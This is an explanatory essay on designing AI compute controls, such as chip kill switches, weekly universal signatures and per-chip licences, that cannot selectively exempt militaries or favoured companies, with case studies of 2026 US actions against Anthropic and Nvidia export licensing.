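# Designing AI controls that cannot selectively exempt powerful actors

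## What would it mean for a control to be unable to exempt anyone?

Governments control dangerous technologies with licences, bans, inspections and technical locks, but nearly all of these let someone exempt a chosen party. For example, a ministry can grant a waiver, or a prosecutor can decline to bring a case. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a control could stop either everyone it covers or no one, so that even the people who run it could not make an exception. Such a control would be especially hard to apply to armed forces. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *d/acc* (2025) that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. He added that any safety rule a government passes would by default exempt its own military and the companies close to it.

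A halt on large-scale AI training shows the difficulty. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would stop developers in the United States from working on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that penalties could reach 20 years in prison in some cases, and that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

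Suppose that a halt of this kind became law and the commercial laboratories obeyed it, but the defence department went on training a large model in its own data centre. This scenario is hypothetical and does not describe the Sanders and Casar bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their own summary, extends the permanent ban on superintelligence to every "person or entity". A halt with a military exception would still stop most of the work on the day it began, because private companies do most AI development (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). But it would also leave many chips and researchers idle, and only the defence department could legally employ them. Companies with defence contracts would have good reason to move their research under the military's roof.

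Part of this pattern has already appeared. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), an arm of the US defence department, made the AI laboratories shut down AI cryptography research. An order to the laboratories does not by itself stop the NSA from doing the same research.

### Exemption and targeting

An exemption frees a particular actor from a control that binds others in the same position. Targeting applies a control to a particular actor but not to others in the same position. Selective enforcement occurs when those who run a control exempt or target an actor, whether or not the written rule allows it. A defence ministry that keeps training AI models under an official waiver is exempt, and so is one that keeps training them because nobody will prosecute it.

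Whether a control exempts someone depends on who counts as being "in the same position". A halt that applies only above a certain amount of computing power allows a university's small experiment without exempting it, because the experiment does not pose the danger that the halt addresses. An army that trains a model above the limit is in the same position as a company that does so. This distinction is easiest to maintain when the rule describes an activity, such as how many chips run for how long, and does not mention who owns them. A ministry that wants an exemption will argue that its position is different because its purpose is defence, and sometimes it will have a reasonable argument.

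An authority that can treat actors differently can usually both exempt and target them. Suppose it can allow or block each of three actors, A, B and C, separately. It then has eight possible settings. Two are uniform, because they allow everyone or block everyone, and the other six are selective. C is exempt if only A and B are blocked, and targeted if only C is blocked. With *n* actors there are 2ⁿ settings, and still only two are uniform. A control has the all-or-nothing property when its only two settings are to act on every covered actor or on none.

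Anyone with the power to refuse individual actors can spare one by refusing all the others, unless that power is capped. For example, an inspectorate that could suspend at most three licences a year could target a company, but it could not spare a favoured company by suspending the rest of an industry.

Export controls are a practical example. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that report their location, which would let a government switch off chips smuggled into a restricted country while identical chips kept working elsewhere. Many people would welcome that use, but the same switch would let its holder shut off the chips in every country except its own. Buterin describes a similar worry in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), about a small group in one country who can "selectively decide" everyone else's standing.

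### Forbidding exemptions, preventing them, exposing them

A law can forbid exemptions, as the "person or entity" wording does for superintelligence, but enforcing it depends on prosecutors being willing to charge a powerful offender. Buterin objects that halts enforced only by law run a much greater risk of ending up with exemptions for militaries.

An engineer can try to make exemptions technically impossible by building a control that has no setting for one actor alone. Buterin proposes a control of this type, a weekly permission that keeps either every large AI chip running or none of them. "Impossible" always depends on assumptions, such as that nobody can forge the permission or rewire the chip. Buterin claims only that there would be "no practical way" to authorise one device alone, and that exempting specific users would be "difficult".

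Another option is to allow exemptions but make them visible or harder to carry out. If every permission must appear in a public register before it takes effect, a government can still grant one to its army, but rivals, courts and newspapers will find out. Inspections have a similar effect, since an army with a secret data centre has to spend money and effort on hiding it. Exposure may achieve very little against a government that does not mind being seen. The advantage of this approach is that it still allows exceptions in an emergency.

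### AI chips and compute

Technical controls of this sort act on AI chips, which are specialised processors for training or running large AI models. In training, computers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Running the finished model is a separate, ongoing use of the same kind of chip. Compute is the processing power available for either.

Data centres house thousands of AI chips because one chip is far too slow to train the largest models. O'Gara and colleagues cite a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable estimate for Nvidia's H100, would need about 8,000 years to do that many. A hundred thousand such chips would need about a month, and O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 as typical for a leading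 developer.

Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a high-end AI chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others, and very few firms can make one. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the best known of the firms that supply the machinery. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so a lock on them would not affect phones, cars or laptops. If these few firms built in a lock, nearly every new AI chip would carry it, but a government with influence over one of the firms could order a batch without it.

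Controlling compute is an imperfect way to control AI. Buterin notes that DeepSeek v3 matched the leading models of its day after a training run costing about $6 million, and he expects that whatever takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years. He still prefers hardware controls to rules based on training cost, because AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations, especially when a method is new. He sees hardware controls as a stopgap that might provide an extra year or two.

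### How a chip can check a permission

A chip that needs permission to run must be able to distinguish a real permission from a forgery. It can do this by checking a digital signature, which is a code that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. A signer is a body that holds one of the keys needed to issue a permission.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, is an example of the arithmetic involved. The signer picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key consists of 33 and the exponent 3. The private key is the exponent 7, which the signer can calculate from the two primes. To sign a message, the signer first reduces it to a short number called a hash, say 4. The signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the public exponent. 16³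 is 4,096, and dividing by 33 leaves 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If a forger changes the message and its hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches. With numbers this small, the forger could factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are vastly harder to factor.

A manufacturer can put the public key in every chip because an owner who extracts it can check signatures but cannot sign a permission. Each permission also needs a date or sequence number, and the chip needs a reliable clock or counter to check it against. Otherwise, an old permission would work forever.

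Whether the signer can favour some chip owners over others depends on the text of the signed message, since the mathematics is the same either way. "Chip 48213 may run until 14 March" is a per-device licence, a signed permission valid for one identified chip, and the signer can issue such licences to some owners and refuse them to others. "Any chip may run until 14 March" is a device-independent signature, which works on every chip because it doesn't name a specific one.

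Recent discoveries have raised doubts about some of that mathematics. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report that US agencies have warned of findings, disclosed by AI companies, that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". A large quantum computer could break RSA, and a presidential order of June 2026 set a deadline of 2031 for moving the most important systems to "post-quantum" signatures that should withstand one. In November Anthropic, an AI company, published a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of these newer schemes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standard than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. NIST (2026), the US standards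 institute, remains confident in its post-quantum standards. For now, a state that wanted to escape a chip lock would probably find easier ways than forging a signature.

CIRG recommends systems in which operators can quickly replace one signature scheme with another. A chip built that way needs an update authority, meaning whoever can change the rules or keys that covered hardware obeys, and that authority could give one customer's chips separate rules or keys. A chip with a permanently fixed scheme avoids this risk, but its lock is worthless once somebody breaks the scheme.

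### Five places where an exemption can enter

If new AI chips needed a signed permission to run, the defence ministry that keeps training during the halt in the earlier example could be exempted through the scope of the rule, the decision to issue or withhold permission, the delivery of the permission, the device that acts on it, or chips supplied outside the scheme.

Legislators set the rule's scope. They may explicitly exempt the ministry or limit the halt to commercial developers. They may also define what is banned in terms that only insiders can measure. For example, a ban based on a system's capabilities will be hard to apply to a classified model that no outsider can test.

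With per-device licences, the official who issues permission can renew the ministry's licences and let everyone else's lapse. A device-independent signature applies to every device, so the official can only decide whether to sign for all of them or none.

Delivery is easier to overlook, but a signature that would work on every chip helps only the owners who receive it. The signers could announce a halt, sign in secret, and give the signature to the ministry on a memory stick. Every other chip would accept the same signature, but the other owners would never receive it. A state could also target a rival by cutting its network connections, so that the rival's chips miss a permission meant for everyone.

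The ministry also physically possesses its chips and has laboratories and time, so it might disable the check inside them. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors", and treat it as an open research problem. An update authority could also disable the check with software.

The remaining issue is the supply of chips outside the control. Covered hardware means the chips that carry a given control, and older, foreign or secret chips may not carry it. Suppose covered hardware provides 95 per cent of the world's compute and the ministry owns the other 5 per cent. When the halt begins, the ministry's share of all running compute rises from 5 per cent to 100 per cent.

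An actor needs only one way around a control to be exempt from it, and closing one makes the others more attractive. A ministry that can no longer count on a licence, for example, has a reason to stockpile old chips.

### Two tests

The first question to ask of any proposed control is who could still be exempt from it. Answering that requires identifying, for each of the five places, who could get past it, whose help they would need, and whether anyone else would notice. Under a law with case-by-case approval, the exempt actor may be anyone the regulator favours. With a universal signature, it may be a state that can open up its own chips or one that never depended on covered chips.

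A control that cannot exempt anyone also rules out useful exceptions. According to Roll Call, Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke of the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. If signers could only authorize all covered chips or none, they could not keep a hospital's diagnostic model running on those chips during a halt, or let researchers continue testing a dangerous model for safety. They also could not stop one reckless company while leaving the rest of the industry at work.

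## How do AI rules exempt or single out powerful actors now?

Legislators mostly exempt militaries from today's AI laws openly, by leaving defence outside the laws' scope and publishing their reasons. Decisions about individual companies are harder to judge, because in 2026 American officials made several of the most important ones by private letter, by informal request or under unpublished rules.

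### Military exclusions in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems based on their purpose. Article 2(3), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems that a public body or private company sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption therefore applies to a firm that builds a targeting system for an army as well as to the army itself.

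The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act's preamble, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* page, keeps a system within the Act if its maker sells it for both military and civilian purposes. The Act therefore applies to a model that a company offers to both hospitals and an army, but not to a separate, almost identical version built for the army alone. A defence ministry and its supplier can thus obtain the exemption by arranging the purchase this way.

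European legislators gave two main reasons for exempting military AI. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the legislators considered international law, which already governs military force, the better framework for military AI. Both reasons are public and apply to every member state's army, so there is little sign of favouritism. But they concern who should regulate military AI, and do not show that it is less dangerous than civilian AI.

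According to a critique on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the exclusion took shape late in the negotiations and does not fit the EU courts' case law. Another objection in the critique is that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing and stays within the Act. An interior ministry could try to exempt a police system from the Act by describing its purpose as national security.

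The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, has a broader exclusion in its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the treaty entirely. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The defence exclusion follows from the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which put national defence outside its remit.

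American state laws reach the same result less directly. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks to exclude lawful activity of the federal government. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade a disclosure that SB 53 required, the contract would prevail. These exceptions have an ordinary constitutional basis, because US states have little power to regulate federal agencies.

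New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California uses the same figure for its heaviest duties. A revenue test would not cover a model that the government trained for itself, because an army or an intelligence agency has a budget rather than sales.

Three proposals in Congress would give civilian officials more power over AI. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping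 its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

Putting a civilian agency in charge would not by itself bind the military. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but a defence laboratory that trains a model for its own use may never release it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would apply earlier, during development, by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

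The enacted laws and the treaty exempt the military through the scope of the rule, the first of the five places described earlier. The three bills would also allow exemptions through the second, the decision to issue or withhold permission, because a regulator that can block one model at a time can treat two similar companies differently.

### A review framework that outsiders cannot read

The federal government already reviews some new models through a voluntary process. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and officials help to choose those partners. The order expressly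 does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

Under the order, officials use classified tests to assess a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, a military agency, consults others and then decides which commercial models are dangerous enough to review. The order has no equivalent process for models that government agencies train themselves.

Three days later, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There are reasonable arguments for both steps, since the NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks and people who defend government networks need to see a dangerous tool before attackers do. But the two steps also make the government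 both a reviewer of these models and one of their most favoured users.

The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with technology companies three days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on those meetings, reported that it covers closed models, whose developers don't release the internal numbers needed to run them, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

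The framework leaves out open models entirely. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that these models did not yet match the most advanced American products, and that the administration wanted to avoid rules so heavy that the United States would lose the race with China. While the gap lasts, the developer of an open model is arguably in a different position from OpenAI or Anthropic, so leaving its model out is not an exemption in the sense used here. If an open model caught up, leaving it out would be an exemption. There would then be a stronger case for reviewing it than for reviewing a closed model, because nobody can withdraw an open model after people have downloaded it.

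The order classifies the threshold for coverage but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that leaving the framework unclassified did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the companies at the August meeting included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini's sources also mentioned various smaller companies. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that smaller and open-source developers were largely excluded from the preview, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text.

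A company that has read the framework can plan a release around it, finding out early whether a model is likely to be covered and allowing a month for the review. A competitor that has not read it may learn of the rules only when officials call. The first company has an advantage even if every official applies the framework honestly.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the framework's text on 1 September. Its motion said the executive branch had asserted a new and undisclosed authority over frontier models (Protect Democracy, 2026). Its case summary, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), argues that the administration has a history of trading favourable treatment and of retaliating against AI companies. The government soon produced 132 pages of records, but almost everything of substance was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation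 framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers and the people who may read it among the unknowns.

The framework could allow selective enforcement through its scope, which depends on a classified threshold, or through the choice of trusted partners. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. That report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases. There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to favour a particular company, but outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism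 because they cannot compare a company's treatment with the rule.

### The licence letter to Anthropic

The government's best-documented action against particular models came ten days after the executive order. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that he required the company to obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to them, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched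 both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a legal instrument designed for a single recipient. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Like a per-device licence for a chip, the letter applies to a single target.

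The government had a serious security argument. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone using it could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. In Axios's *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the letter, an official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. According to Reuters (2026), the letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models.

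That reason does not fully explain why the order was so broad. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but his order applied to foreign nationals from every country. The Harvard Law Review essay also criticizes him for not explaining which military uses the models made possible.

Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is also disputed. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's internal numbers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export-control office treated remote access to software as something other than an export. One argument for the government's side is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak, because the same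 regulations do not count a release of finished software as a "deemed export" even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The order also bypassed some of the usual checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control office, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick, treated the order as a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the rest of the industry. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

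On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the licence requirement. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex to his letter and to their foreign employees, but gave no such permission for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes passages that describe "significant progress" in talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after he had imposed it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

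Each step used the second entry point, the decision to issue or withhold permission. The first letter restricted one company, and the annex then exempted named organisations from the restriction. Choosing them had a plausible public reason, since hospitals, banks and power companies need to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. But approved organisations also gained an advantage over similar ones left off the list.

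The public record does not settle whether Lutnick targeted Anthropic. Its competitor OpenAI was also restricted. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown the model to the government first and limited the release at the government's request, while Anthropic had gone ahead with its own release. Anthropic may therefore have been treated more harshly because it refused to pause, or because its model had a safety flaw that OpenAI's did not share. Its older quarrel with the Pentagon may also have contributed.

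Mayer Brown suggests that once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, they could have published a uniform control for any model with those features. Anthropic could then have compared its treatment with everyone else's.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The older dispute began over the terms of the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

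On 27 February 2026, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted a directive to the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither post cited any legal authority, according to Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. The Pentagon followed with formal letters dated 3 March, and Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) states that one written determination, also dated 3 March, did not reach it until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

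The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, which led to two lawsuits. Section 3252 lets it exclude a supplier from defence contracts, while section 4713 can reach contracts across the federal government. Both can also restrict a supplier's role in other contractors' work, so the damage to the supplier can extend well beyond its own sales to the government. A legal analysis in Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

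The first rulings differed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March while the case continued, and criticised the Pentagon in a 43-page opinion. But on 8 April the appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026), and scheduled a hearing for May.

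At that hearing, Anthropic's side argued that Hegseth should have tried less intrusive measures first. It said the government could stop buying Claude if the model did not meet its needs, without issuing a declaration that damaged Anthropic's reputation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) also reports the company's view that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing and could do the same to any contractor.

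The government's case rested on Anthropic's continuing influence over its models. In the terms used for chips, Anthropic is Claude's update authority. A military that relies on a supplier's software for an operation has good reason to ask whether the supplier might change it at a bad moment, especially if the supplier has already objected to some of the military's plans. The Lawfare analysis accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised worrying questions about reliability, but concluded that the designation exceeded the statute and that the findings required by law did not hold up.

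In August the California court ruled that the section 3252 designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Pentagon told the Washington appeals court that this ruling did not help Anthropic there, because the section 4713 designation was a separate action under a separate law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

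The designation is another use of the second entry point, this time to deny a company access to government business. It comes closest to proven retaliation of any case here, because a court found that one of the two actions was retaliatory. The other court's ruling makes it hard to extend that finding to the whole dispute.

Developers of closed models can usually change them after selling access, which is a difficulty for the government's case. If that ability is enough to make a supplier dangerous, Anthropic's competitors pose much the same risk, and the Pentagon singled out Anthropic by designating it alone. The government could reply that Anthropic is different because it had announced limits on military use and might enforce them through the software. That would be a real security reason, but it depends on the same speech that the California court held the government had punished.

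### Chip licences for China

Officials can also sell or bargain over exceptions. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China its H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. According to the company's securities filing that month, the official reason was that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

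By August the government was willing to issue licences in return for money. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated him down. In its next quarterly filing, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment.

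Trump then announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent. In January 2026 the export-control office published more general terms. It would consider applications case by case for chips below a stated performance level. Exporters had to have the chips tested independently in the United States, and could send China no more than half the volume of a product that they sold to American customers. Buyers had to show that they had procedures to prevent prohibited uses, including military ones.

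Officials made all of these exceptions by granting permission, although the exceptions also affect the supply of powerful chips abroad. The January terms are less selective than the August bargain because any manufacturer with a qualifying chip can apply. But officials can still approve one Chinese customer and refuse another, and an applicant may find it hard to tell whether a refusal was due to a security concern or a failed negotiation.

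The payments make the security reasoning hard to follow. Taking 15 per cent of the revenue did not make the H20 safer to export, and if the chip was already safe enough, there was little security reason to require a licence. In July 2025 Lutnick publicly offered another justification, that selling China less advanced chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That may be right, but it would support granting the licences without a payment.

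## How could one permission signal cover every AI chip?

American officials could treat Anthropic and Nvidia's customers individually because they gave or refused permission to one company at a time. Under Vitalik Buterin's proposal in *d/acc*, each large AI chip would need new signatures every week to keep running. The same signatures would work on every chip, so officials could not use them to permit one company and refuse another.

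### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin made the proposal in January 2025 in response to critics from the AI safety community, who had objected that the defensive technologies he favoured would come too late if superintelligence was only a few years away. His first choice for regulation was legal liability for harm, but he admitted that liability does not solve the problem of militaries and other "above-the-law" actors. He offered the chip lock in case governments needed something stronger.

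Manufacturers would put a trusted security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received "3/3 signatures" once a week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military affiliation. Buterin doesn't name the bodies, and choosing them would be difficult. Because all three must sign, any one could stop the covered hardware by not signing.

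The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical time. A training run that normally takes a month would take ten months on a tenth of the compute, and more than eight years on a hundredth. Buterin thinks the delay would be valuable because people achieve far more in a year of "wartime mode" than in many years of complacency. He suggested the pause button again in December 2025, in reply to Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

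He prefers a technical lock mainly because legally ordered shutdowns risk "slippery-sloping into exemptions for militaries etc". A government enforces a legal shutdown one data centre at a time, so it can exempt one and keep the others closed.

Buterin gives no example of a shutdown that eroded in this way. The military exclusions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty only partly support his worry, because the drafters included them from the start. Lutnick's restriction of Mythos 5, which he later lifted for named organisations, is closer to what Buterin describes.

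Buterin also expects the lock to do little harm to developers until somebody uses it, which assumes that the three bodies sign reliably in normal times. He thinks the inconvenience of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. If the signers withheld permission, harmless work would stop too. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a full-chip kill switch the "bluntest mechanism" available.

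*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a similar requirement to supplement export controls, which restrict some countries but not others. AI chips might need periodic authorisation from the company that provides them. Buterin objects that export controls start from the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side", and he would rather limit everyone equally.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

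*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes in detail a lock that gives each chip its own permission. It proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

A block has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance and each operation lowers it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's calculations fail. Petrie chose a lock that stops the chip by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Buterin's lock also needs no "off" signal.

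To get a licence, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, who signs it with a private key and sends the signature back. The block then checks the signature against the nonce, using a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.

The nonce prevents replay, the reuse of an old permission. If the owner saves yesterday's licence and submits it today, the block will have generated a new nonce and will reject the old licence. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, and he estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, a new nonce would have about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an old one.

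The large number of blocks makes the lock harder to remove, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the neighbouring circuits. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Petrie would also mix several block designs on each chip so that one flaw could not defeat every block. A state with its own chip laboratories would be much harder to stop than a smuggler.

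Each nonce comes from one block on one chip, so an authoriser can stop a single chip by refusing to sign its nonces. Petrie's paper does not cover who should make these decisions.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that puts a similar lock in firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip. Each licence names a chip and allows it a certain amount of work. In Petrie's example, the limit is 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie lists using one licence on many chips as a possible attack, since it could unlock thousands of them.

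Buterin's scheme depends on one signature working on every chip, but that would defeat the purpose of Petrie's firmware, which is meant to make smuggled and stolen chips useless. A universal signature would keep those chips running along with the legal ones. O'Gara and colleagues likewise recommend individual licences for chips exported to countries where theft or illegal resale is likely.

### Quotas for individual operators

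Licences can also set different limits for different owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set compute quotas and issue licences to hardware operators. If each licence ran one chip for a week, an operator with 1,000 chips would need 52,000 licences to run them all for a year. A regulator that issued 26,000 would limit the operator to half that computing time.

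Al Ramiah and colleagues call their system a "Compute Pause Button". Unlike Buterin's, it would let the authority refuse to renew licences for individual chips, either because someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country or because it was linked to a "disallowed actor". This would be useful against a criminal group, but it would also let whoever defines "disallowed" cut off a competitor or exempt a friendly army.

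Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported in March that US officials were discussing a limit on how many H200 chips each Chinese company could buy. Officials can't use a sales quota to stop chips after delivery, but a licence inside each chip would let them reduce a buyer's quota at any time.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include licences in firmware. The paper's categories do not separate locks that can stop one chip from locks that can only stop all of them, so readers cannot tell from the comparison how many proposals would allow exemptions.

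### Why a week number cannot name a chip

In simplified form, one of Petrie's security blocks carries out this check:

```
when the chip powers on:
    allowance = 0

to get permission:
    nonce = new random number
    send nonce to the signer
    receive signature
    if signature is valid for nonce:
        allowance = allowance + licence_amount
    discard nonce

before each operation:
    if allowance > 0:
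        allowance = allowance - 1
        do the operation
    else:
        block the operation
```

Buterin does not write out a check for his scheme, but a simple version would be:

```
at the start of each week:
    week = current week number
    receive signature_1, signature_2, signature_3
    if signature_1 is valid for week under key_1
       and signature_2 is valid for week under key_2
       and signature_3 is valid for week under key_3:
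        run until the week ends
    else:
        stop
```

In the second check, the chip itself works out what the signed message should be, and that message contains only the week number. The signers cannot add anything to it. If they signed "week 1,412, chip 48213 only", every chip, including chip 48213, would reject the signature because the messages would not match.

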